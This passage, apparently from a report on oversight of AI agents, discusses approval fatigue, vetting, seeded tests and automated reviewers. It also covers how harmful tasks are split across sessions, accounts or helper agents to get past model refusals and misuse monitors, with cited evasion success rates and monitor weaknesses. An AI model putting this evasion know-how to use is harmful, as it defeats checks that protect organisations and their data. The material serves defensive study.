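Retries weaken the check. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, which is fair to honest people who sent the wrong document. But if dishonest applicants had an independent 30% chance of passing each time, about 66% would pass within three attempts, and the probability that someone who eventually passed was dishonest would fall only to about 1 in 1,500. The reviewer should keep earlier applications and compare them with the new one.

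A second check helps most when it uses a different source. If two checks rely on the same business register, a fraudulent entry there will defeat both.

### Checking the use afterwards

Export control officials have long checked the purpose of a sale both before and after approving it. Under American rules, a company may need a licence to sell sensitive goods abroad, such as advanced electronics, and has to say who will use them and for what. US Commerce Department officials can visit the buyer before deciding on the licence, to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need. They can also visit after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. If officials can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, the department can add it to a public Unverified List, which makes further sales harder.

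Later inspections can catch a lie that was impossible to disprove at the time of approval. The prospect of a visit may also deter some dishonest buyers. But officials can't visit everyone, and a buyer can move the goods after the inspectors leave. Inspectors also concentrate on suspicious buyers, so the share of visits that uncover a problem would be a poor guide to how common misuse is among all buyers.

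AI providers have begun to ask similar questions about end use. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October 2026, says the company considers whether someone could divert the abilities it grants or force the user to hand over access. The company also considers who the work is ultimately for and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Approved organisations need separate permission to use Claude on security work for their own customers.

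After approval, providers monitor what users do instead of inspecting their premises. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. In some ways this is better than a visit, because it is continuous and the provider can end access immediately. But a provider can see a user write an attack tool without seeing where they run it. Visits also have limits, since an export inspector may find a machine without learning everything its owner has made with it.

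For the customer table, an equivalent check would be to ask the supplier a day later whether the records arrived. If they didn't, something is wrong. If they did, that proves less than finding a machine in the right factory, because a machine can only be in one place, while the employee could send one copy of the table to the supplier and another to a competitor.

To detect a second copy, the company could add a few invented customers to each upload, each time using different email addresses that it controls. If a competitor later writes to one of these addresses, the company knows that the data leaked and which upload it came from. This wouldn't prevent the theft, but the company could still act against the thief.

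### What honest people pay

Vetting is hardest on people without an institution behind them. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access or apply directly for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are, because both are for organisations. OpenAI also excludes anyone under 18 and people in some regions. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which check led to it, so an honest applicant may never find out what went wrong. It makes sense to withhold explanations from people who would use them to improve a forgery, but doing so also hides the company's own mistakes.

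Organisations seem to get more access because they are easier to verify and have more to lose. A registered firm has an address, an officer who signs for it and a reputation. Its purpose can still be dishonest, because state-sponsored attackers may find it easier than a lone researcher does to set up a company with a year of history. A fairer scheme could let an established researcher or a software project vouch for an individual, who would start with limited access. Whoever vouched would share the blame for misuse.

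Vetting also requires sensitive information. An individual may have to hand over a government ID and an image of their face, and let the provider keep a record of their security work. These records could reveal unfixed flaws, and a thief who obtained them would have a list of security specialists and what they were working on. Providers should therefore delete identity documents after checking them, and store work records separately with tighter access.

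Stolen identities are the obvious way around a document check. A live selfie makes it harder to use somebody else's passport, and a hardware key stops an attacker who only has the account's password. Neither helps if the passport's real owner applies and then works for the attacker, for money or under threat, because verifying who the applicant is doesn't tell the provider who the work is for.

A company that wants to protect its customer table can avoid most of these drawbacks because it already knows who its employees are and the contract specifies where the data should go. The approver can call the supplier, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone's identity documents.

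## Keeping approval from becoming a reflex

An approver can call the supplier about a suspicious upload only if they are still reading the requests. People who answer many prompts a day often stop reading them, and an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how far this can go.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

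Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

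A gate that needed a yes from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Even so, one would expect such a drop if people gradually stop reading.

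People may be more careful with their own work. The testers had no code, data or money at stake and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do much harm. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. It doesn't say how it chose the commands. Nor does it say how many harmless ones the reviewer blocked in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

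The experiment also tested an obvious danger, which testers could see if they read the command. An employee's request to upload the customer table, however, looks the same whether it is for a theft or a migration. People in the same conditions would therefore probably catch a hidden purpose less than 13.6% of the time.

### How people answer prompts at work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% of these rules allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is much the same. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

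Developers report both careful review and habitual approval of agents' requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. But 76.6% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

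Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than among the others.

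Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve things without close review: 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Telling approvers about past incidents probably won't change much on its own.

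### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate can come from careful review or from rubber-stamping. If 3% of requests deserve a refusal, a perfect approver will approve 97%. A careless approver who refuses 3% at random will have the same rate but catch only 3% of the bad requests. To tell them apart, an organisation has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic's experiment is informative because the researchers planted the bad request themselves.

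The rise from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous, since people may be reading less or agents may be asking for fewer things that users don't want.

Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of them. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. A permission prompt may come after dozens of others the same afternoon, and the user may have to work out what the command does. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to steer an agent, while refusing a single command can leave the user unsure what the agent will try next. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

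The gap therefore suggests that people still say no when they understand the question and have a preference about the answer. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, so they don't show that people are good at spotting danger in a plan.

Some people approve without reading because they supervise by interrupting the agent instead. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code users. New users used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting is a sensible way to handle a bad edit, which the user can see and undo, but it fails for an upload because stopping the agent afterwards doesn't bring the data back.

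### Why approvers stop examining requests

At least four causes are at work, and they need different remedies.

Approval can become a reflex through habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

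Approval rose with experience, but the study does not show how much of the rise came from carelessness. The agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. They argue that the drop in comments points to less effort, but reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults. The rise is also smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the researchers compare the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews.

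People are more likely to miss a danger when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People seem to give up sooner once they have learned that there is usually nothing to find. If one upload in 1,000 is a theft, the approver is looking for something ten times rarer than a tool that appears in one picture in 100.

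Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right answer 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An agent's request is also a suggestion, since it implies that the action is the right next step. An approver who knows less about databases than the agent does is in a similar position to the least experienced radiologists.

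The last cause, loss of skill, develops over months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. Mitchell and colleagues expect something similar among people who oversee agents, because the more work an agent does, the less practice its overseer gets at the work they judge.

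### Judges and insurance doctors

Other institutions have relied on human approval for much longer. Police in the United States often need a warrant, a judge's permission, to carry out a search. In 2025, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that police in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when the judge opened each application and when they decided:

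| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for all applications | 3 minutes 3 seconds |
| Median time for an approval | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Median time for a denial | 6 minutes 54 seconds |
| Fastest tenth of approvals | 57 seconds or less |
| Approved at the first attempt | Over 93% |
| Approved in the end | 98% |

These times are upper limits, because the clock kept running if the judge did something else. Longer applications took hardly any more time than short ones (correlation 0.07). The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved applications.

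Some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve warrant applications than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long. It is hard to see how the applications alone could explain such differences. The researchers also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were too vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors. High approval rates and quick reviews could still have an innocent explanation, because police have good reason to submit only applications that will succeed, the legal standard is low, and an experienced judge knows where to look. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many applications should have failed or how long a proper review takes.

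The form may encourage approval. A Utah judge has to give a reason to deny a warrant, but can approve one by submitting a document that the software has mostly filled in. This difference may explain some of the extra time that denials take.

Reviewers can also refuse by reflex. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a program to compare patients' diagnoses with a list of acceptable tests and treatments and flag claims that didn't match. According to former employees, the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

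Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payments, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them.

The doctors had little reason to slow down. They received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled, and few patients were likely to expose a mistake, since Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. In the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover older people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned, according to a congressional inquiry that ProPublica reported. These were different decisions from the batch denials, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that would be overturned could be much lower.

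An organisation can't tell from an approval rate, whether high or low, how careful the reviews are. It should also consider what happens to an approver who takes longer. If colleagues complain about every delay and nobody ever notices a bad approval, approving every request is the easiest way to do the job.

### Asking less often

Reducing the number of prompts is one of the best-supported ways to keep approval from becoming a reflex. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 clinicians responded to computer reminders. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

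Filtering out safe requests also makes dangerous ones less rare among those the approver reads. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that approvers miss as many as the volunteers in the picture experiment did. An approver who reads all 1,000 misses 30% of the dangerous ones and catches seven. If a filter instead passes only 90 requests to the approver, including nine of the dangerous ones, one in ten is dangerous. The volunteers missed 16% at that frequency, so the approver would catch seven or eight while reading less than a tenth as many requests. The filter wrongly removes one dangerous request, but the approver's lower miss rate more than makes up for it. People may not miss dangerous commands at the same rates as they miss things in pictures, so this only illustrates how the effect could work.

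Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will review them more carefully. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who saw 10 prompts approved slightly more of the assistant's overreaching actions than people who saw 18. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, or perhaps people trusted the filter and relaxed.

Too many prompts can lead users to stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

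### Showing the effect of an action

In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. A prompt such as "Delete 4,200 invoices, with no backup" would be much easier to understand. The surrounding software should work out the effect, for instance by running the command on a copy of the files, because the agent's description could be wrong.

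The experiment by Hossain and colleagues in the previous section supports this, since people approved fewer harmful requests when the screen gave them more facts. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. That could be because diffs help people notice problems, or because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

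Information matters even to people who are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they missed a third of the threats. Its author agrees that several commands were ambiguous, because the danger depended on how the player's computer was set up. The players still did much better than Anthropic's testers. The two groups saw different commands, but it probably helped the players that the point of the game was to find threats.

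### Making the approver think first

An approver who has to give a reason can't approve a plan just by clicking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the closest evidence, from a test of several ways to interrupt quick agreement. Its 199 participants made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice immediately with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

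Written reasons can turn into a formality, because an approver who has to fill in a box will soon have a stock sentence to paste. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of nearly 250 drug-related search warrants in San Diego, where police often justified searches with standard phrases instead of describing the facts of the case.

A question works better if its answer changes from case to case. For the customer table, the form could ask how many records the supplier's contract covers, so that the approver has to open the contract. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what evidence would change the approver's mind. Answering either question at every prompt would be exhausting, so the designer should reserve them for actions that could do serious harm. Unlike in Utah, refusing should take no more effort than approving.

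A compulsory delay is less promising. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a timer would make police wait longer without necessarily making judges read more. An approver could likewise leave the request open and answer email until the approval button becomes active.

### Rotation and shorter shifts

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. They didn't test either idea. In their data, among people who reviewed several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents, although the groups were small. If that pattern holds, moving reviewers to another agent won't restore their attention, and they may need a different kind of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between tasks with and without AI, which would also help people keep their skills.

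When approvers rotate, a new one may not know that the team is changing suppliers. A company could rotate people within a small group who all know the work.

The evidence for shorter shifts is old but fairly strong. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he describes a test in which people watched a pointer move around a dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Approving requests is more varied than watching a dial, so half an hour isn't necessarily the right limit. An organisation could find its own limit by checking when its approvers start to miss more test cases.

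### Test cases with feedback

A seeded test is a case with a known right answer, placed among real requests to see whether the approver catches it. Such tests may improve attention as well as measure it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more careful when searching for rare targets, without success. But a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback kept people more alert after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

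An approver could start a shift with a few minutes of practice cases, half of them harmful. The organisation could then mix occasional tests with the real requests and tell the approver straight away about any they miss. The software must block the test action even if the approver approves it, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) specifies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or more training.

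Approvers may also benefit from seeing their own records. The judges who spoke to de Figueiredo and colleagues were shocked that any review took less than a minute. The researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on reviews, and they propose random audits in which another judge reviews an hour of decisions. Studies of tax compliance suggest that people take more care when they know someone may check their work.

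Measurement can backfire, though. If managers reward long review times, approvers will leave requests open, and if they reward refusals, approvers will turn down legitimate requests from honest colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that these records are a form of workplace surveillance. A company that wants accurate data should use the records to improve the gate and adjust workloads, and keep them out of pay decisions.

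### The case for replacing the approver

These remedies take time and money, and a model that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is already available. It can check every request without getting tired, and it spares users the interruptions. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use its automated reviewer complete about 25% more code changes, although the most productive teams may have been the first to switch.

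A model is also easier to correct than a workforce. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with attacks made up of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it protects, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate also fell on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

This argument is convincing for routine commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so they would have added almost nothing as a second check. Asking a tired person to confirm the reviewer's decisions would mostly create more prompts.

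But the programmer Simon Willison notes that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Unclear instructions are also a problem. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer with 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, possible damage or level of risk wasn't. Yan, summarising this work, reports that automated systems missed some actions that went too far. Copies of a model are also likely to share blind spots, so an attacker who finds one can use it against many organisations.

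Anthropic says its reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the word "careful" is important. An approver who caught half of the 116 missed commands would leave 58. That could easily justify ten minutes of a specialist's time before an agent changes a live database, but not before it runs a routine test.

People who are asked to approve only high-stakes changes may be poorly prepared when one arises. After repeated blocks, Claude Code hands control back to the user, who may have seen no prompts for hours and must then judge an unusual situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more a system does by itself, the less ready its operator is when it needs help. When control returns to the user, the screen should explain the task so far and what the reviewer blocked, and the user should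 have time to catch up before deciding. For the most serious actions, it is better to name an approver in advance and keep them in practice.

### What attention cannot supply

Suppose a company does all of this for its customer table. The approver gets two requests a day and catches every seeded test. An employee then submits a request to send 100,000 records to a file-sharing account "for the supplier migration". The approver reads every line, confirms that the file and the account match the request, and approves it, and the employee takes the records to a competitor.

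The approver wasn't careless. The plan would be identical for a legitimate purpose and for theft, so its likelihood ratio is 1 whether the approver is rested or exhausted, and closer reading couldn't have revealed the theft. The perfect score on the seeded tests shows that the approver notices the problems those tests contain. If they contain only dangerous commands, the score doesn't measure whether the approver can detect false purposes.

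Fewer prompts at least leave the approver time to look for evidence outside the request. A ten-minute call to the supplier could expose the theft, which rereading the request would not do because it only shows what the agent is about to do.

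## Reviewing related requests together

An approver can look for evidence outside a request, starting with earlier requests. Suppose an employee exports 10,000 customer records for a sales report, then another 10,000 to test a mailing tool, and continues until ten exports have covered all 100,000 customers. If ten approvers each see one export, none of them will know that the employee has all the records.

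### Three forms of intent laundering

Intent laundering means presenting a request so that its harmful purpose no longer shows. It takes three forms:

- Rewording changes the description, as when an employee calls a theft a supplier migration.
- Splitting divides the task into requests that each look ordinary.
- Using an intermediary means passing the request through another agent or a colleague, so that the approver doesn't see who wanted it or why.

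In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) use the phrase more narrowly, to mean removing overtly alarming language from the harmful prompts in standard safety tests. They found that models which had seemed reasonably safe became unsafe when given the reworded prompts.

Checking the stated reason against a supplier's contract helps less when an agent splits a request than when it rewords one, because each part may have a genuine reason.

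### Ten correct approvals and one theft

An approver who sees one export of 10,000 records for a sales report should probably approve it. Sales teams need such reports, and nearly everyone who asks for the data is honest. The approver could even confirm that the report exists. The same is true of the mailing test and the other eight exports. The harm comes from the employee keeping all ten files, which isn't part of any of the requests.

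Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe how an attacker can divide a harmful goal into components that each look harmless and ask for them in separate sessions. The attacker keeps the results from every session, while the agent starts each one with no memory of the others.

Researchers tried two harmful tasks on nine models. The average success rate was 18.7% when they asked for everything in one prompt, 26% when they spread the components over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a separate session for each component. Splitting the task made little difference with some models. The other models' refusals seem to have the same weakness as an approver who sees one request at a time.

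### What ten weak signals add up to

Reviewing requests together can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If each request has its own likelihood ratio, and the requests are independent, the combined ratio is the product of the separate ones. The table shows the result for ten requests when one employee in 1,000 has a harmful purpose:

| Likelihood ratio of each request | Combined ratio | Probability of a harmful purpose |
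|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.26% |
| 1.3 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 51% |

A single request with a ratio of 1.3 raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.13%, and no sensible approver would refuse it for that reason. Ten such requests justify asking a question, and ten with a ratio of 2 justify stopping the work until someone has investigated.

Small errors in these estimates also multiply. Nobody can measure whether a request is 1.3 or 1.1 times as likely under a harmful purpose as under a harmless one, but over ten requests the combined ratio is about 14 at 1.3 and less than 3 at 1.1. The calculation is therefore better for choosing which sequences a person should review than for deciding who is guilty.

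Independence here means that once we know an employee's purpose, seeing one request doesn't change how likely they are to make the others. This is often untrue; a new reporting project, for example, might lead an honest employee to make all ten requests. If the first request makes the other nine certain whatever the purpose, those nine add no evidence and the combined ratio is still 1.3.

Requests can also be stronger evidence together than the product of their ratios suggests. Suppose that in a given week 10% of honest employees export customers' names and 10% export order histories, independently, so that 1% do both. Thieves make each export just as often, but always make both in the same week. Each export then has a ratio of 1, so the product of the two ratios is also 1. But 10% of thieves and only 1% of honest employees make both exports in a week, so the pair has a ratio of 10, which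 a reviewer can see only by considering the exports together.

The reviewer should count reassuring evidence too, because otherwise any agent with a long enough record will look suspicious. But ordinary work shouldn't cancel out a warning sign, because an agent with a harmful purpose would also do ordinary work.

### Records, running totals and triggers

To review related requests together, a company needs a record of them. Each entry should include the principal, the project, the data, the destination, the stated purpose and the approver's decision. The software should take as much of this as possible from the agent's tool calls, so that an employee can't hide the connection between two exports by labeling them differently.

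Reviewers could sort the record by principal to find one employee who has given ten reasons for exporting parts of the same table, or by project to find several employees or agents each exporting part of it. Sorting by destination would also help, because a thief who works through colleagues still needs the files to end up somewhere the thief can reach.

The running total should count distinct customers. Someone who exports the same 10,000 customers ten times may only be updating a weekly report, but ten exports of that size with no overlap would cover the whole table. An approval screen could then show: "This export would bring the employee's total to 70,000 of 100,000 customers in 12 days, for seven stated purposes."

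Most requests can go through the usual gate, with a person reviewing the whole sequence only when something triggers it. For the customer table, sensible triggers would be:

- The employee's total passes a quarter of the table within 90 days.
- A request supplies the missing part of a dangerous combination, such as the key that links anonymous order histories to names.
- Someone submits a smaller version of a request that an approver has refused.
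- Files from several projects go to the same new destination.

A limit that resets every midnight would let a thief take a little each day. A longer period catches slower thefts but also flags more honest work. People who know the limit can stay just below it, so the company should also review some sequences of requests at random.

The reviewer then needs to ask about the sequence as a whole. For ten exports, the most useful question may be which earlier files still exist and who can open them.

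### Monitors that read a whole conversation

Simple totals work for records and money, but many tasks have no obvious quantity to add up. Researchers have therefore tested models that read a sequence of requests and estimate whether it is harmful.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on a collection of about 6,200 simulated conversations. In some of these, the user had split a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests. The researchers limited false alarms to 10% of harmless conversations. Four of the monitors, all using the same model, did as follows on the split tasks:

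| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag came at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, on its own | 78% | 33% |
| The user's requests together, with the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a model first extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps a monitor notice that something is wrong, but judging when to flag it is harder. A flag counted as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. The researchers chose each monitor's best sensitivity separately for the two columns, so a monitor with one fixed setting could do worse.

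An early flag is less disruptive at an approval gate than in a system that blocks people automatically, because the approver can ask a question and let the work continue. But if most flags concern harmless preparation, approvers will learn to dismiss them.

With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step, even though no harm had occurred. A company might want to know about such attempts, but its records should distinguish them from completed actions.

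One model wrote all of the agent's messages and simulated the tools. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on this test don't show that a monitor can resist somebody trying to evade it.

### Monitors that follow a user across sessions

A thief can start a new conversation for each request, so some monitors keep a history for each user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had a monitor keep up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and judge them together. They measured accuracy as the chance that the monitor rated a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judging requests together instead of separately raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger one.

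Keeping the most suspicious requests to review together works better than keeping the most recent, because an attacker can push harmful requests out of a list of recent ones by sending harmless ones. Even so, false alarms rose considerably when attackers mixed a few harmful requests into many harmless ones.

Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user instead of a selection of messages. Experts first list the components that each known harm requires. After every session, a model marks which components appeared in the agent's output, and the software adds them to the inventory. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing. The system flags the user once the inventory contains a set share of the components for any one harm.

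In a test with 336 scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately found only 44.6% of the attacks, although 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet found 75.0%, and its published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. If half of the test scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, with one attacker in 1,000 users, only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

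Magnet keeps an inventory of what the agent has given users and ignores what they say they want, because they can reword it. This defends well against false explanations, but it shows what a person could do, not what they intend. An honest writer of security training might collect the same components as an attacker, and may eventually fill the inventory because it never shrinks. Magnet also can't detect a harm that no expert has listed.

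### Monitors that compare accounts

An attacker with several accounts can give each one a different part of the task. Anthropic's investigators identified the 2025 spying campaign by piecing together separate sessions, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, try to do something similar automatically. Their monitor works in three steps:

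1. A model gives each request a score for how suspicious it looks.
2. Software groups the request with others of similar meaning, whichever accounts they came from.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests, another model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest.

Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The researchers hid attacks among ten or 100 times as many harmless conversations and compared the new monitor with one that read each conversation separately:

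| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped in both cases, but both monitors still refused many harmless conversations. At a rate of 1.47%, a monitor would refuse about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones.

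Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months attacking it. They found two weaknesses, and the researchers improved the design in response. The monitor also caught attackers who reused variants of one trick across accounts. But Brown and colleagues say an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the parts can still avoid detection.

### When one agent instructs another

An agent can be the intermediary in intent laundering, even if nobody planned it. In a large task, the agent that received the principal's request (the orchestrator) often writes instructions for several helper agents and combines their results. Each helper receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so an automated reviewer that compares the helper's actions with "what the user asked for" is comparing them with what the orchestrator asked for.

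Say a user wants a summary of the customer table for a new supplier. The orchestrator decides that the full table would be useful to the supplier and tells a helper to upload it. To the helper's reviewer, the upload looks like something the user explicitly requested.

Anthropic added two checks to Claude Code for this reason. Before the orchestrator hands over a task, the reviewer compares the instruction with the real user's messages and can block it. This is the best time to check, because the instruction can still be traced to an agent. When the helper has finished, the reviewer reads everything it did, in case it picked up planted instructions from a web page or file. If the reviewer finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them on.

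A warning may stop the orchestrator from relying on bad results, but it can't undo an upload, so the helper's individual actions also go through the usual checks. Anthropic doesn't give separate error rates for the checks at hand-over and return.

Neither check would stop a theft that the user had asked for. A malicious principal can also run the orchestrator on another system, so that the provider of the helpers would see only what look like unrelated sessions. In a 2026 experiment by Brown and colleagues, a weaker model completed none of a set of hard security tasks alone, but completed 37% to 40% of them by directing stronger helpers that each saw only part of the task.

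A company that runs its own agents can make delegated work easier to review. Every hand-over should carry the principal's identity, the original request and the project number, in a form the orchestrator can't alter. The helpers should also share the approved limit. If an approval covers 100,000 records and the orchestrator starts five helpers, giving each helper the full limit would allow 500,000 records in total.

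### How American banks add up cash

Banks have decades of experience with people who split transactions. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress. Since 1987, they have also had to add up smaller transactions if they know that these are by or for the same person, so three deposits of $4,000 on one day lead to a report.

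A customer could instead deposit $9,000 on each of two days. Each day's total is below the threshold, but the bank must report transactions that seem designed to avoid it. Deliberately splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is also a crime. The IRS, the American tax agency, notes that the government can legally seize the money even if it came from a legal source.

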